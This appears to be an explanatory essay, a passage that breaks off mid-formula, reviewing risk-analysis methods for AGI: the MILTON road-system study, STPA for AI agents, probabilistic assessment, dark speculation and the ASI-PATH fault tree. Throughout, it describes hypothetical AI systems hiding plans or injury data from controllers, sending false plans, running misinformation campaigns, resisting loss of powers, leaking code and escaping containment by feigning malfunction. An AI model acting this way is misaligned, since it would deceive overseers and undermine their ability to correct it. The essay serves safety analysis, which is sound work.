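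The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which functions of today's road system an AGI could take over. In the other two, they drew up an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system in layers, from its purposes down to the physical objects that serve them. They relied on an existing model of how organisations control Australian road transport and on their own experience in road safety research.

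They gave MILTON four goals:

- safety, meaning fewer crashes, injuries and deaths
- efficiency, meaning less congestion and shorter journeys
- environmental protection, including lower emissions
- economic performance, meaning a cheaper transport system that supports growth

Six of the eight researchers then met for two days to apply Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) to the description. EAST represents a system as three networks, which show its tasks, its agents and the information they use. The other two researchers reviewed the results.

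MILTON's task network has five main tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. Two tasks are linked if, for example, one follows the other or affects its outcome. The researchers drew 15 of the 20 possible one-way links, a density of 0.75. The five tasks contain 37 smaller ones. People monitor only the management of the AGI.

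The social network contains 33 agents. In EAST an agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of technology, so the list includes cyclists, police, insurers, cameras and MILTON. The information network has 41 items. Some are ordinary, such as traffic status and crash data, while others concern the AGI, including its plans and its "imagination", the researchers' term for its simulations of different courses of action.

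### Following one broken link

The researchers searched these networks for risks with a method called Broken Links. Stanton and Harvey introduced it in 2017, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, as an alternative to lists of human errors. They treat accidents as failures to pass on information. In 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving harbour because nobody had told the bridge that the bow doors were open.

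To apply the method, an analyst combines the networks to find which information should pass along each link between two tasks or two agents. The analyst then takes each item on each link in turn, assumes it does not arrive, and writes down what would follow.

One of MILTON's links connects it to its controllers, the people who supervise it. This link should carry MILTON's plans, among other items, so that the controllers can check that MILTON intends to do what its programmers wanted. The analyst assumes that the plans do not arrive, which leaves the controllers unable to keep an appropriate level of control over MILTON. McLean and colleagues list this as a risk of MILTON removing itself from human control.

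The entry ends there, but an example from elsewhere in the paper can illustrate how the failure might play out. The researchers suggest that MILTON might run a social media campaign to get human drivers off the roads, because people make mistakes at the wheel. If this were the missing plan, the controllers could not veto it and might first hear of it from angry motorists. Whether they could stop it would depend on details missing from the entry, such as whether they can cut off MILTON's access to social media. The entry also does not give a reason for the missing plan, and it would be the same for a software fault, a badly designed screen or deliberate concealment.

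### What the researchers found

The analysis identified 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. A risk could belong to several categories. For instance, if MILTON lacked information on the status of the vehicles connected to it, it could not manage them safely or efficiently.

| Category | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
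| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of separate risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

The categories add up to 488 because they overlap. The researchers also recorded whether each risk would hold back learning or improvement, and almost all would. Without detailed crash data, for example, MILTON could not learn about new causes of crashes, and the roads would not become safer.

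Safety has 61 times as many entries as self-preservation, but this does not mean that safety problems are 61 times as likely. The researchers did not estimate how often any link would fail or how much harm a failure would cause. The number of entries also depends partly on how finely they divided the information. If they had split "traffic status" into speed and congestion, each broken link that carried it would have produced two entries instead of one, with no increase in danger on the roads.

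Several entries can also describe the same failure. At least five of the ten risks of removal from control between agents are on the link from MILTON to its controllers, and concern MILTON's plans, behaviour, awareness, imagination and explanations. If the whole link went down, all five would happen at once.

### An AGI in a combat aircraft

The same eight researchers also imagined an AGI that operates an uncrewed combat aircraft. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) analysed it first, in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*. They used a related method, Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes, in which the analyst considers failures of the items in an abstraction hierarchy instead of the links in a network. They concluded that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other things the system was supposed to protect, or became too intelligent for people to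 manage, rather than when it performed poorly. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023), in *Summoning the demon?*, applied three methods to the aircraft and reached the same conclusion.

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version, combining Broken Nodes with Broken Links. It sorts the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Enfeeblement usually refers to people losing abilities because they rely on machines.

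According to Salmon and colleagues, conventional safety management had not encountered two of these categories, goal alignment and super-intelligence. Existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks. The other categories need new controls, which the researchers divide into controls on developers, within the AGI, and in the wider system of people and organisations.

This result is more useful than a count because it separates problems that defence engineers already know how to handle from those they do not. It is weaker as confirmation of the MILTON study, because the same people worked on both and knew the literature on goals and superintelligence before they began. The evidence would be stronger if an independent team reached the same categories from a different starting point.

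Analysts no longer have to invent every part of the aircraft's specification. OECD's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax* (2026) records that BAE Systems presented Brontanax, the UK's first autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft, at the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026. It is designed for electronic warfare and precision strikes and relies on AI to operate autonomously. Analysts could take the airframe, weapons and chain of command from a real programme and would have to imagine only the general intelligence.

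### How much depends on the people who wrote the world

McLean and colleagues chose MILTON's owner, goals and connections, and different choices would have led to different risks. Government ownership removes the race between developers that featured in their 2021 review. A private operator might also have a commercial reason to hide crash data. The researchers used the four goals as categories, so the goals affected the results. MILTON depends on widespread surveillance, and the researchers discussed privacy, human rights and fairness when they designed it, but none of these became a category.

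The imagined world also contains assumptions about how AI works. In one entry for removal from control, MILTON's objectives do not pass from the people who manage the AGI to its operations, so it may start to follow its own. This treats goals as a message that is either received or not, but a system trained like current models could acquire the wrong goals even if every link in the network was working.

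The researchers did not consider the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, such as cyberattacks, even though it communicates through apps and social media. They also acknowledge omitting interactions that do not involve MILTON, such as those between police and drivers. At most 64 of the 546 links in their social network could involve MILTON, so they apparently never broke most of the links.

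That omission matters because a change in one part of a system can move the risk to another. Stanton and Harvey's original example was a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets imitated missiles skimming the sea. The Navy raised the jets' minimum flying height, which made the exercise safer for the pilots. But the ships' crews then had less realistic practice against low missiles, which increased the risk to them in a real attack. An analysis limited to the pilots' links might have missed the added risk to the crews.

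Because Stanton and Harvey were studying an existing operation, they could also ask someone who knew it to correct their networks. They argued that the method depends on involving the people a failure would affect. McLean and colleagues had nobody outside the team check their networks or risks for MILTON, and explained that no experts were available because nobody was developing such a system. This is only partly convincing, because traffic controllers, police officers and cyclists could have said whether their parts of the network were realistic, even though nobody has run MILTON.

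One researcher broke MILTON's links, a second reviewed the results, and the others then revised them. Reviewers can easily correct an entry that looks wrong, but are less likely to notice a missing one. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a test of a similar method, individual participants performed poorly compared with an expert analysis, but pooling their answers significantly improved the results. Several people could have broken MILTON's links separately and combined their lists.

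Tests of Broken Links are not very encouraging. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether analysts got consistent results when they repeated their work and whether those results matched a benchmark. Broken Links and two rival methods all had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace, and Broken Links did not perform best. However, each method had a different analyst, so the best result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method. No benchmark exists for an AGI, so nobody can count how many real risks the MILTON team missed or how many of its 363 entries are false alarms.

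### Missing information and deliberate action

Broken Links finds failures to pass on information more readily than deliberate actions by the AGI. McLean and colleagues try to cover both by allowing that MILTON might withhold information intentionally, for instance to hide a rise in injuries so that it doesn't lose some of its powers. The two cases need different safeguards. A second communication channel would help if the first broke down, but if MILTON decided what to send through both, the controllers would need a source of information that it did not control, such as hospital records.

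A system can also mislead people without breaking a link. If MILTON sent its controllers a false plan, the information would arrive on time and the analyst would have no broken link to examine. The researchers mention dishonesty as a possible consequence when MILTON fails to explain its decisions, but the method has no separate step for false information or for harmful actions that MILTON takes while all its communications are working. Stanton and Harvey noted that the method focuses on an action's consequences rather than its causes. They did not intend it to predict accidents, and they warned that analysts can never know whether their list is complete.

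The aircraft studies suggest a partial remedy. In 2022, Salmon and colleagues used Broken Nodes alone and found conflicts between the AGI's goals and other values, perhaps because an abstraction hierarchy includes a system's purposes and values as well as its communications. Combining the two methods, as they did in 2024, gives the analyst more than one way to look for the same danger.

### The case for a concrete system

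McLean and colleagues argue that describing MILTON in detail revealed risks that research on AGI in general had missed. Their clearest example is public relations, which is relevant to few discussions of a generic AGI. But a system that manages a state's roads needs the public to accept it. If MILTON gave people too little information about how well it was meeting its goals, they might lose trust in it and demand its removal.

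The network also showed how MILTON might influence people. It would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, so it would have to reach them through apps and the media. Personal apps, police and social media were the most prominent agents in the network. The researchers therefore worried that MILTON might use misinformation to change how people travel. It might also lobby the government, or pressure insurers to charge human drivers more. These risks are more specific than a general warning about manipulation, so a designer can act on them. For example, the government could require human approval for every public message MILTON sends.

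Looking at the finished network revealed this danger, which Broken Links did not find. This supports the researchers' case for building a concrete world, even if the search method has weaknesses. In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon makes a similar argument about AI in general, that safety controls must cover all the interactions in the wider system and not only the AI.

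Some of the findings apply whether or not AGI arrives. McLean and colleagues point out that police often collect information in crash reports for legal purposes rather than to prevent crashes. The people who manage roads now need better data, as MILTON would, and a government could fix the reports without waiting until 2050.

So much detail may lead readers to mistake an imagined world for a forecast. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, argue that people who make conjectures about a technology's consequences need systematic ways to consider the uncertainty in them. An analyst could do this for MILTON by writing several versions of the world, such as one in which a private company owns the system and another in which a dozen competing systems share the roads. If the controllers lost track of the AGI's plans in every version, the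 analyst would have reason to think that hazard did not depend only on the original design. If a hazard appeared only under government ownership, the analyst could say so, and a state that planned to hire a private operator would know to look for other hazards.

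## Finding hazards without a fixed list of uses

An imagined world such as MILTON gives analysts one set of uses to examine. People will find other uses for a general-purpose system, so analysts also need ways to look for hazards without starting from a list of tasks.

In an invented example, a housing association (a non-profit landlord) rents a general-purpose AI agent for its office. The agent can read and send email, edit tenants' records and pay invoices, but a manager must approve payments above £500. The staff have not decided what else they will use it for.

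### Why a list of components is not enough

In failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering method, analysts go through a system's components one at a time, asking how each could fail and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. For example, a pump might stop, leak or run too slowly, and analysts can use the plant's design to work out what would follow.

This method suits some parts of the housing agent, such as the connection to the bank, which could drop out or send a payment twice. It does not suit the language model, because the model can produce almost any text and the effect of a wrong answer depends on the task. Dividing the model into smaller parts helps little. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI models with power networks, where engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators,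 transformers and breakers. Neural networks do not divide neatly into parts like these. An AI system can also fail in ways its designers never listed, for example by meeting its objective through unexpected means.

Some harms do not require a failure. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Suppose the manager asks the agent to cut repair costs, and it writes such persuasive emails that tenants withdraw genuine requests, even though every component has worked. In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis on military risk assessment, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) similarly argue that analysts who concentrate on component failures can overlook hazards that exist before anything breaks.

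### Bradley's objection to the risk standard

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, describes a general process in which analysts identify risks, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and decide what to do. It does not require them to start from components. In 2020 Bradley argued that this process would fail for artificial superintelligence, starting with the first step, identifying risks.

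Nobody has a record of what such a system would do, and people tend to imagine it behaving like a person. A risk manager might expect it to break into a network, spread and take over computers, and prepare well for that, but Bradley thought a superintelligent system would probably do something subtler. Reactor analysts can estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by combining component failure rates, but Bradley pointed out that they at least know which accident they are modelling.

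Bradley also argued that risk management works best when a hazard stays the same while people plan for it. Professional criminals and terrorists study defences and find ways round them, and a superintelligent system could do the same. Bradley therefore proposed watching for signs of intent, a method adapted from crime prevention. Sensors would track the AI system's power use and processor activity, and a separate AI system would alert a person to anything abnormal.

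The argument about adaptation is stronger because it applies even to risks that the analyst has found. Guarding against one route may lead the system to take another. The argument about unknown risks does less damage to the standard, which lets users choose their techniques and recommends combining several when events are highly uncertain. Bradley replied that all the techniques would share the same flawed assumptions. If so, the objection also applies to Bradley's own proposal, since somebody has to decide in advance which signals would reveal bad intent. A general-purpose agent's processor activity varies with its work, and a superintelligent system could presumably keep it within the normal range.

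Bradley also criticised the standard for its poor handling of common causes, which are single faults that disable several safeguards. Reactor analysts routinely look for these, so the weakness is not inherent in risk analysis. Bradley's case shows that an organisation can follow ISO 31000 and still miss the most important risks, though a more structured search might help.

### From losses to causes

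System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to search for hazards without a fixed list of uses. Analysts start from the harms people want to prevent and look for commands that could lead to them. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes how to apply it to the most capable AI systems.

Analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people involved consider unacceptable. For the housing association, these might be a tenant coming to harm, a tenant wrongly losing a home, or the association losing money.

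The analysts then list hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the agent pays someone the association does not owe. Reversing this gives the safety constraint that the agent must not make such payments.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and systems can direct which others, and what information they get back. The manager gives the agent instructions, approves large payments and can suspend the agent. The agent sends payment orders to the bank. It also sends the manager a daily report, while the bank sends its statements to an accountant.

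Analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check:

| How the command could be unsafe | The manager's command to suspend the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent goes on paying false invoices |
| Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances | Urgent boiler repairs stop during a cold spell |
| Someone gives it at the wrong time | The money has already gone |
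| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The agent restarts before anyone has found the fault |

Finally, they look for causes. The manager might fail to suspend the agent because its daily report lists the false invoices as genuine. Or the manager might wrongly assume that the bank checks invoices, or lack the authority to stop a system the whole office depends on. Each cause suggests a remedy. For example, the bank could also send its statements to the manager, who would then have information that the agent could not alter.

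None of this requires a list of tasks, because the hazard of a wrong payment exists whether the agent is hiring builders or buying office chairs. A new task that uses the same connections leaves the diagram unchanged, although it may add to the list of losses. STPA also covers commands that arrive and do harm. Broken Links, the method McLean and colleagues used on MILTON, largely misses these.

However, the analyst needs a control structure to draw. The housing association has one, but for an AGI with no known owner or connections, the analyst would have to invent one. The hazards would then depend on that invention, as they did with MILTON.

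### STPA applied to a frontier AI agent

Mylius tried the method on an imagined AI company that uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The analysis concentrates on one loss, the leak of confidential material such as code, and works through four unsafe commands in detail.

In one scenario, security staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the system down because the company wants some urgent research finished. They may believe closer monitoring is enough, or be unable to overrule the research managers. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nothing checks the result. A component-by-component analysis could find the bug but would be less likely to find the commercial pressure, because no component has failed in that case.

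Mylius compared the results with an earlier safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for the same imagined deployment. STPA identified causes that the safety case could usefully have addressed, but this is weak evidence that STPA is the better method. The safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The exercise began with 18 hazards from an existing threat model, so it tested whether STPA could explain known hazards, not discover new ones.

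Mylius cites a Google trial of STPA on a working system. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, using the method to analyse the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google says that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging given how little labour the analysis took, although the trial did not concern AI and the judgement relied on hindsight.

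STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. Gregorian and Yoo suggest rating how well the safeguards work and using the rating in place of a probability. The rating can help a manager decide which hazards to deal with first, but it is not an estimate of how often any of them would cause harm.

Because STPA divides the work into small, defined steps, Mylius expects language models to take over some of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that assist with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. An analyst who uses AI to extend a list of hazards therefore has to analyse the AI tool as well.

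### Starting from what the system has

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the reactor analysts' method, to general-purpose AI by changing where the search begins. Their index of hazards has four main headings:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as an understanding of cybersecurity or human psychology
- affordances, meaning the inputs, connections and surroundings that allow the system to act
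- impact domains, meaning the parts of individual life, society and the natural world where harm occurs

Assessors take each entry in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask how it could contribute to harm. For the housing agent, they might keep its abilities fixed and suppose that it could edit every record the association holds. They can also examine combinations. Skill at persuasion may do little harm by itself but is more dangerous in a system that knows which tenants are in debt and can email them.

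The assessors then trace paths in both directions. The association's analyst can start from an impact domain and work backwards from a tenant losing a home. A record of unpaid rent could lead to an eviction, and the agent can edit records, so it could cause an eviction by crediting one tenant's rent to another. If the analyst had started from a list of two uses, answering tenants' questions and paying contractors, they would have looked for misleading answers and mistaken payments, and might have missed this hazard.

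The backward search looks for other causes of a known harm. An analyst can also start from the same affordance and look for other harms it could cause. For example, an agent that can edit records could delete a note saying that a tenant depends on an electric breathing machine. An electrician who checked the record might then cut off the power.

Assessors assign each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands, which run from about one in ten or more down to less than one in a trillion. The system's overall result is the highest risk level that any scenario receives, so that averaging can't hide a severe scenario. The result is the same whether one scenario or 50 reach that level, but a separate table shows how many do.

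Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible when the uses are unknown, but the framework has had little testing. Risk experts reviewed it and liked its two-way search, while the workbook that puts it into practice was still an early version in initial user trials. Assessors can use the index to decide where to look, but they still have to think of the specific hazards themselves. Nobody has yet shown that assessors who use the framework find more of the important hazards than assessors who don't.

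### Inventing the outcomes

An analyst can't work backwards from a harm that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for finding such harms. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. The procedure is meant to move events out of the last group by imagining them systematically.

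They take an exercise in American terrorism insurance as their model. The US Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, the time and the wind so that each insurer could work out which of its customers would be affected.

For AI, one group would write a similarly detailed account of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order and under what circumstances. A useful account also includes a point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. A separate group with experience in insurance underwriting would then estimate how often such a catastrophe would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers would combine these figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the result and begin another round.

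The calculation is simple for a single kind of catastrophe. If λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected yearly loss is λξ. Suppose the underwriters expect an event once in 200 years, with a loss of $40 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. Analysts who do not take part in the exercise might still think of the scenario, with probability π. On average, their estimate falls short by

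(1 − π)λξ

If π is 0.25, the shortfall is $150 million a year.

An average of $200 million does not show how large the disaster would be, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also calculate the variance, which measures how much losses vary from year to year. It equals λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance in the loss from a single event. If every event costs exactly $40 billion, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about $2.8 billion, or 14 times the expected loss.

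The formula for the shortfall assumes that the underwriters' figures are correct on average, so it does not prove that speculation makes estimates more accurate. If the underwriters consistently exaggerated, every new scenario would make the total less accurate. Keeping the two groups separate provides some protection, since the people who write a frightening scenario do not decide how likely it is. But the underwriters may be alarmed too. Carpenter and colleagues accept that one inflated estimate could then be enough to make a regulator prohibit a technology, especially in the early rounds. They do not report testing the procedure on AI.

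Speculation could also help malicious people, who might learn from the published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with what people want) might choose an action that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private for this reason, although secrecy would make it harder for analysts to share what they have learned. Bradley's problem of an opponent that adapts to the plan therefore remains.

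### When can the analyst stop?

Every method reaches a point where the work looks finished, but hazards can still be missing:

| Method | The work looks finished when | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Analysts have considered how every component could fail | Harm that occurs when everything works |
| STPA | They have checked every command in four ways | Losses, people or commands that nobody put in the analysis |
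| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Assessors have sampled each heading and written down why they stopped | Scenarios they did not sample |
| Dark speculation | Another scenario would cost more than it is worth | Events that nobody has imagined |

STPA has the clearest finishing point. Analysts answer four questions about each command in the diagram, so 20 commands give 80 questions, and a reviewer can see whether every question has an answer. The reviewer cannot tell from the answers whether the diagram is complete.

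Carpenter and colleagues' rule for dark speculation weighs the cost of writing and assessing a scenario against the benefits of better estimates, better protection and keeping options open. The rule is less precise than it sounds, because the benefit of another round depends on how bad the next unimagined catastrophe would be, which the analysts don't know. They may see diminishing returns within one category, such as attacks on power grids, and still have no idea whether they have missed another category. The estimate also leaves out whatever nobody has imagined, so the "other" row in Kaplan and Garrick's table stays empty.

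One view is that analysts should report what they have covered, because no method can show that a list of hazards is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues take a similar view. They consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, and ask assessors to record their assumptions, evidence and reasons for stopping.

In a coverage report for the housing agent, analysts might say that they checked all 12 commands in the current diagram, examined only those combinations of abilities and access that involve payments, and ignored contact with other companies' agents. A reader could then see that nobody had examined the combination of persuasion and access to tenants' records. Such a report is more useful than a claim of thoroughness, but it is easy to misread, because full coverage of an index does not rule out hazards that the index omits. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who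 have spent time imagining disasters may become overconfident about the ones they have not thought of.

Analysts can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another team working separately finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 70, which leaves about 30 that neither team found.

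The true number is probably higher. The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, but teams with similar training tend to notice the same obvious ones. This makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimate of missing hazards too low. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep looking.

Coverage also goes out of date when the system changes. If the association connected its agent to the electronic locks on tenants' doors, the analysts would have new commands to check. If the developer replaced the underlying model with a more capable one, the diagram might not change, but the assessors would have to review the agent's capabilities and knowledge again.

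## Drawing the paths that lead to catastrophe

After listing the hazards, analysts draw the events that could lead from each one to harm and how those events combine. They do this before estimating any probabilities.

### Trees and networks

A fault tree starts from a top event, the outcome the analyst wants to prevent, and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the top event is that the housing association pays a false invoice somebody has sent it. This happens only if the agent accepts the invoice and the manager's check fails. The check fails if the manager does not look, or if the agent's report describes the invoice as genuine.

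Gates join the causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, while an OR gate means that one is enough. For independent causes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the rules are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Under the OR rule, the probability of an event is one minus the probability that none of its causes occurs. If the manager fails to look one time in five and the report is wrong one time in 20, the check fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24. If the agent accepts one false invoice in ten, the association pays 0.1 × 0.24, or 2.4 per cent, of false invoices.

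An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and can end in several outcomes. Here the starting event is the arrival of a false invoice. The agent accepts or rejects it, the manager catches it or doesn't, and the bank recovers the money or doesn't. If the bank recovers half of these payments, 1.2 per cent of false invoices cause a permanent loss.

These figures are too low if the agent writes the report, because an agent that mistakes a false invoice for a genuine one will probably report it as genuine. A Bayesian network can include this dependence. An arrow from one variable to another shows that the first affects the probability of the second, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If the report is wrong 90 per cent of the time when the agent has accepted a false invoice, the manager's check fails 92 per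 cent of the time, and the association pays 9.2 per cent of false invoices, almost four times the earlier figure.

An influence diagram adds decisions to such a network. The association could use one to compare sending the bank's statements to the manager with leaving things as they are.

Networks need a lot of information. For example, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. They also found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. If two groups draw the same scenario differently, their results are hard to compare.

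### ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents ASI-PATH, a model that combines a fault tree with influence diagrams to trace how artificial superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe. McLean and colleagues noted that the paper was the only study in their 2021 review to combine controls imposed by society, external restrictions on the AI and the design of the AI itself.

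In the scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself or design better successors. This leads to a takeoff, a series of increasingly intelligent systems that ends in an ASI. The ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

The top event therefore needs an ASI with that advantage AND unsafe actions by the ASI. Each of these has three conditions, and all six must hold:

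| Condition | Further detail in the model | Interventions that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | None | None |
| People create a seed AI | Types of seed AI | Review boards for risky research |
| Containment fails | Limits on takeoff; containment of the finished ASI | Review boards; enhancing human abilities; confinement; enforcement by other AIs |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Methods, kinds of failure and safety measures | Encouraging safety research |
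| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None | None |
| Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely | None | None |

A seed AI could have a new design or emulate a whole human brain. The new designs include AGI and a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at AI research. Brain emulation requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital description and running the simulation. A failure at any step blocks that route but leaves the others open. Barrett and Baum also include branches for "other" types of seed AI, much as Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" row to their table.

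In a hard takeoff, which Barrett and Baum define as one too fast for people to intervene, even enhanced humans could not keep up. The model therefore connects human enhancement only to soft takeoffs. People can try to contain the AI before or after it becomes superintelligent. A superintelligent AI might be free because nobody tried to contain it, or it might escape, for example by pretending to malfunction.

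In the goal-safety branch, developers could prove mathematically, before launch, that the AI's goals will stay safe, or train the AI towards safe goals as it improves. A third branch covers any other method. Each method can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 entries in all.

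The interventions also have weaknesses. Review boards may miss secret projects or have no authority abroad. Enhanced humans might build an unsafe ASI themselves. Enforcement works only if the AIs doing it are able and motivated to stop the others.

### Using the tree without numbers

Each condition in Barrett and Baum's model, ASI-PATH, is either true or false. They assigned no probabilities because many of the inputs were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed a substantial research project. Later work added probabilities, but Barrett and Baum thought the structure was useful without them for explaining the risk, finding the main uncertainties, choosing early signs to watch for and identifying ways to intervene.

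An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents this catastrophe, and the catastrophe cannot be more likely than the least likely condition. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that takeoff is possible cannot consistently give the catastrophe more than a 10 per cent chance, whatever they think about containment or goals.

That ceiling applies only to the scenario in that tree. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), Barrett and Baum drew a simpler tree in which people can also build an ASI directly, without a seed AI that improves itself. A reader who dismisses takeoff would still have to consider this route.

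The choice of top event can also change the calculated probability. In ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum assumed that losing control to an ASI is not in itself a catastrophe, although they recognised that people might disagree. If an analyst made loss of control the top event, the three conditions about goals and deterrence would no longer be necessary, so the probability could only stay the same or rise.

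A fault tree also handles timing badly. The companion chapter compares the problem to a race in which safety measures must be ready before ASI arrives. A measure finished in 2040 would help if ASI came in 2050 but not if it came in 2035. Barrett and Baum suggested adding an event tree with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough might occur.

### AND or OR?

It is easy to choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum first use "or", writing that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the ASI fails. They then restate this with "and", so that an AI must take off and nobody must contain it. The second version makes more sense, because there is no superintelligence to contain if the AI never takes off. If each barrier independently had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 75 per cent with "or" and 25 per cent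 with "and".

For goal safety, they deliberately left the gates open. They list four measures that developers could build into a seed AI before takeoff:

- goals that will be safe once the AI is superintelligent
- stability, so that the goals do not change as the AI improves
- openness to training during takeoff
- any other measure

The gate that joins them carries the label "AND/OR?". With an AND gate, the attempt to make the AI safe before takeoff fails only if all four measures fail, so any one of them is enough for safety. With an OR gate, a single failure is enough to ruin the attempt. If each measure fails independently with probability 0.3, the results are:

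AND: 0.3⁴ = 0.0081

OR: 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.7599

Changing the AND gate to an OR gate raises the chance of failure from less than 1 per cent to 76 per cent, although the four inputs stay the same. To get 76 per cent from the AND gate, an analyst would have to raise each measure's failure probability from 0.3 to about 0.93. Experts could debate whether 0.3 should be 0.4 and still miss the much larger uncertainty about which gate is correct.

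Barrett and Baum suggest giving each possible gate its own probability. With equal weights, the average chance of failure is about 38 per cent. That figure is far from both results, so a decision-maker should see them as well as the average.

The right structure may be neither a simple AND nor a simple OR. Barrett and Baum point out that an AI open to training might not need safe or stable goals at first, because people could adjust them later. They also point out that safe goals may be useless unless they are stable. Suppose both points are correct and there is no fourth measure. The attempt then fails if the AI is closed to training and its goals are unsafe or unstable:

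0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.153

The structure of the diagram depends on several unknown facts about the system. One is whether its goals can change as it improves. If they cannot, it needs no separate measure to keep them stable. The analyst would also need to know whether the system would still accept correction once it was more capable than its trainers, how long takeoff would last, and whether the trainers could tell that the goals had gone wrong. If takeoff lasted an afternoon, the system's willingness to accept correction would be of little use, and its goals would have to be both safe and stable from the start. If takeoff lasted ten years and people could inspect and retrain every version, one measure might make up for the failure of another.

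The analyst also has to know whether the measures would fail together. All four might rest on the same mistaken theory of what makes a goal safe. If they always failed together, both gates would give the same failure probability, 0.3.

### A race between developers

ASI-PATH includes the creation of a seed AI but not how much effort developers put into building one. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model that effort in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier version of the article included in McLean and colleagues' review. They assume that AGI is a single prize that gives the winner a definitive advantage. Their basic model does not require a description of what the AGI does.

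Two teams invest amounts x₁ and x₂. Team 1's chance of winning is:

p₁ = a₁x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

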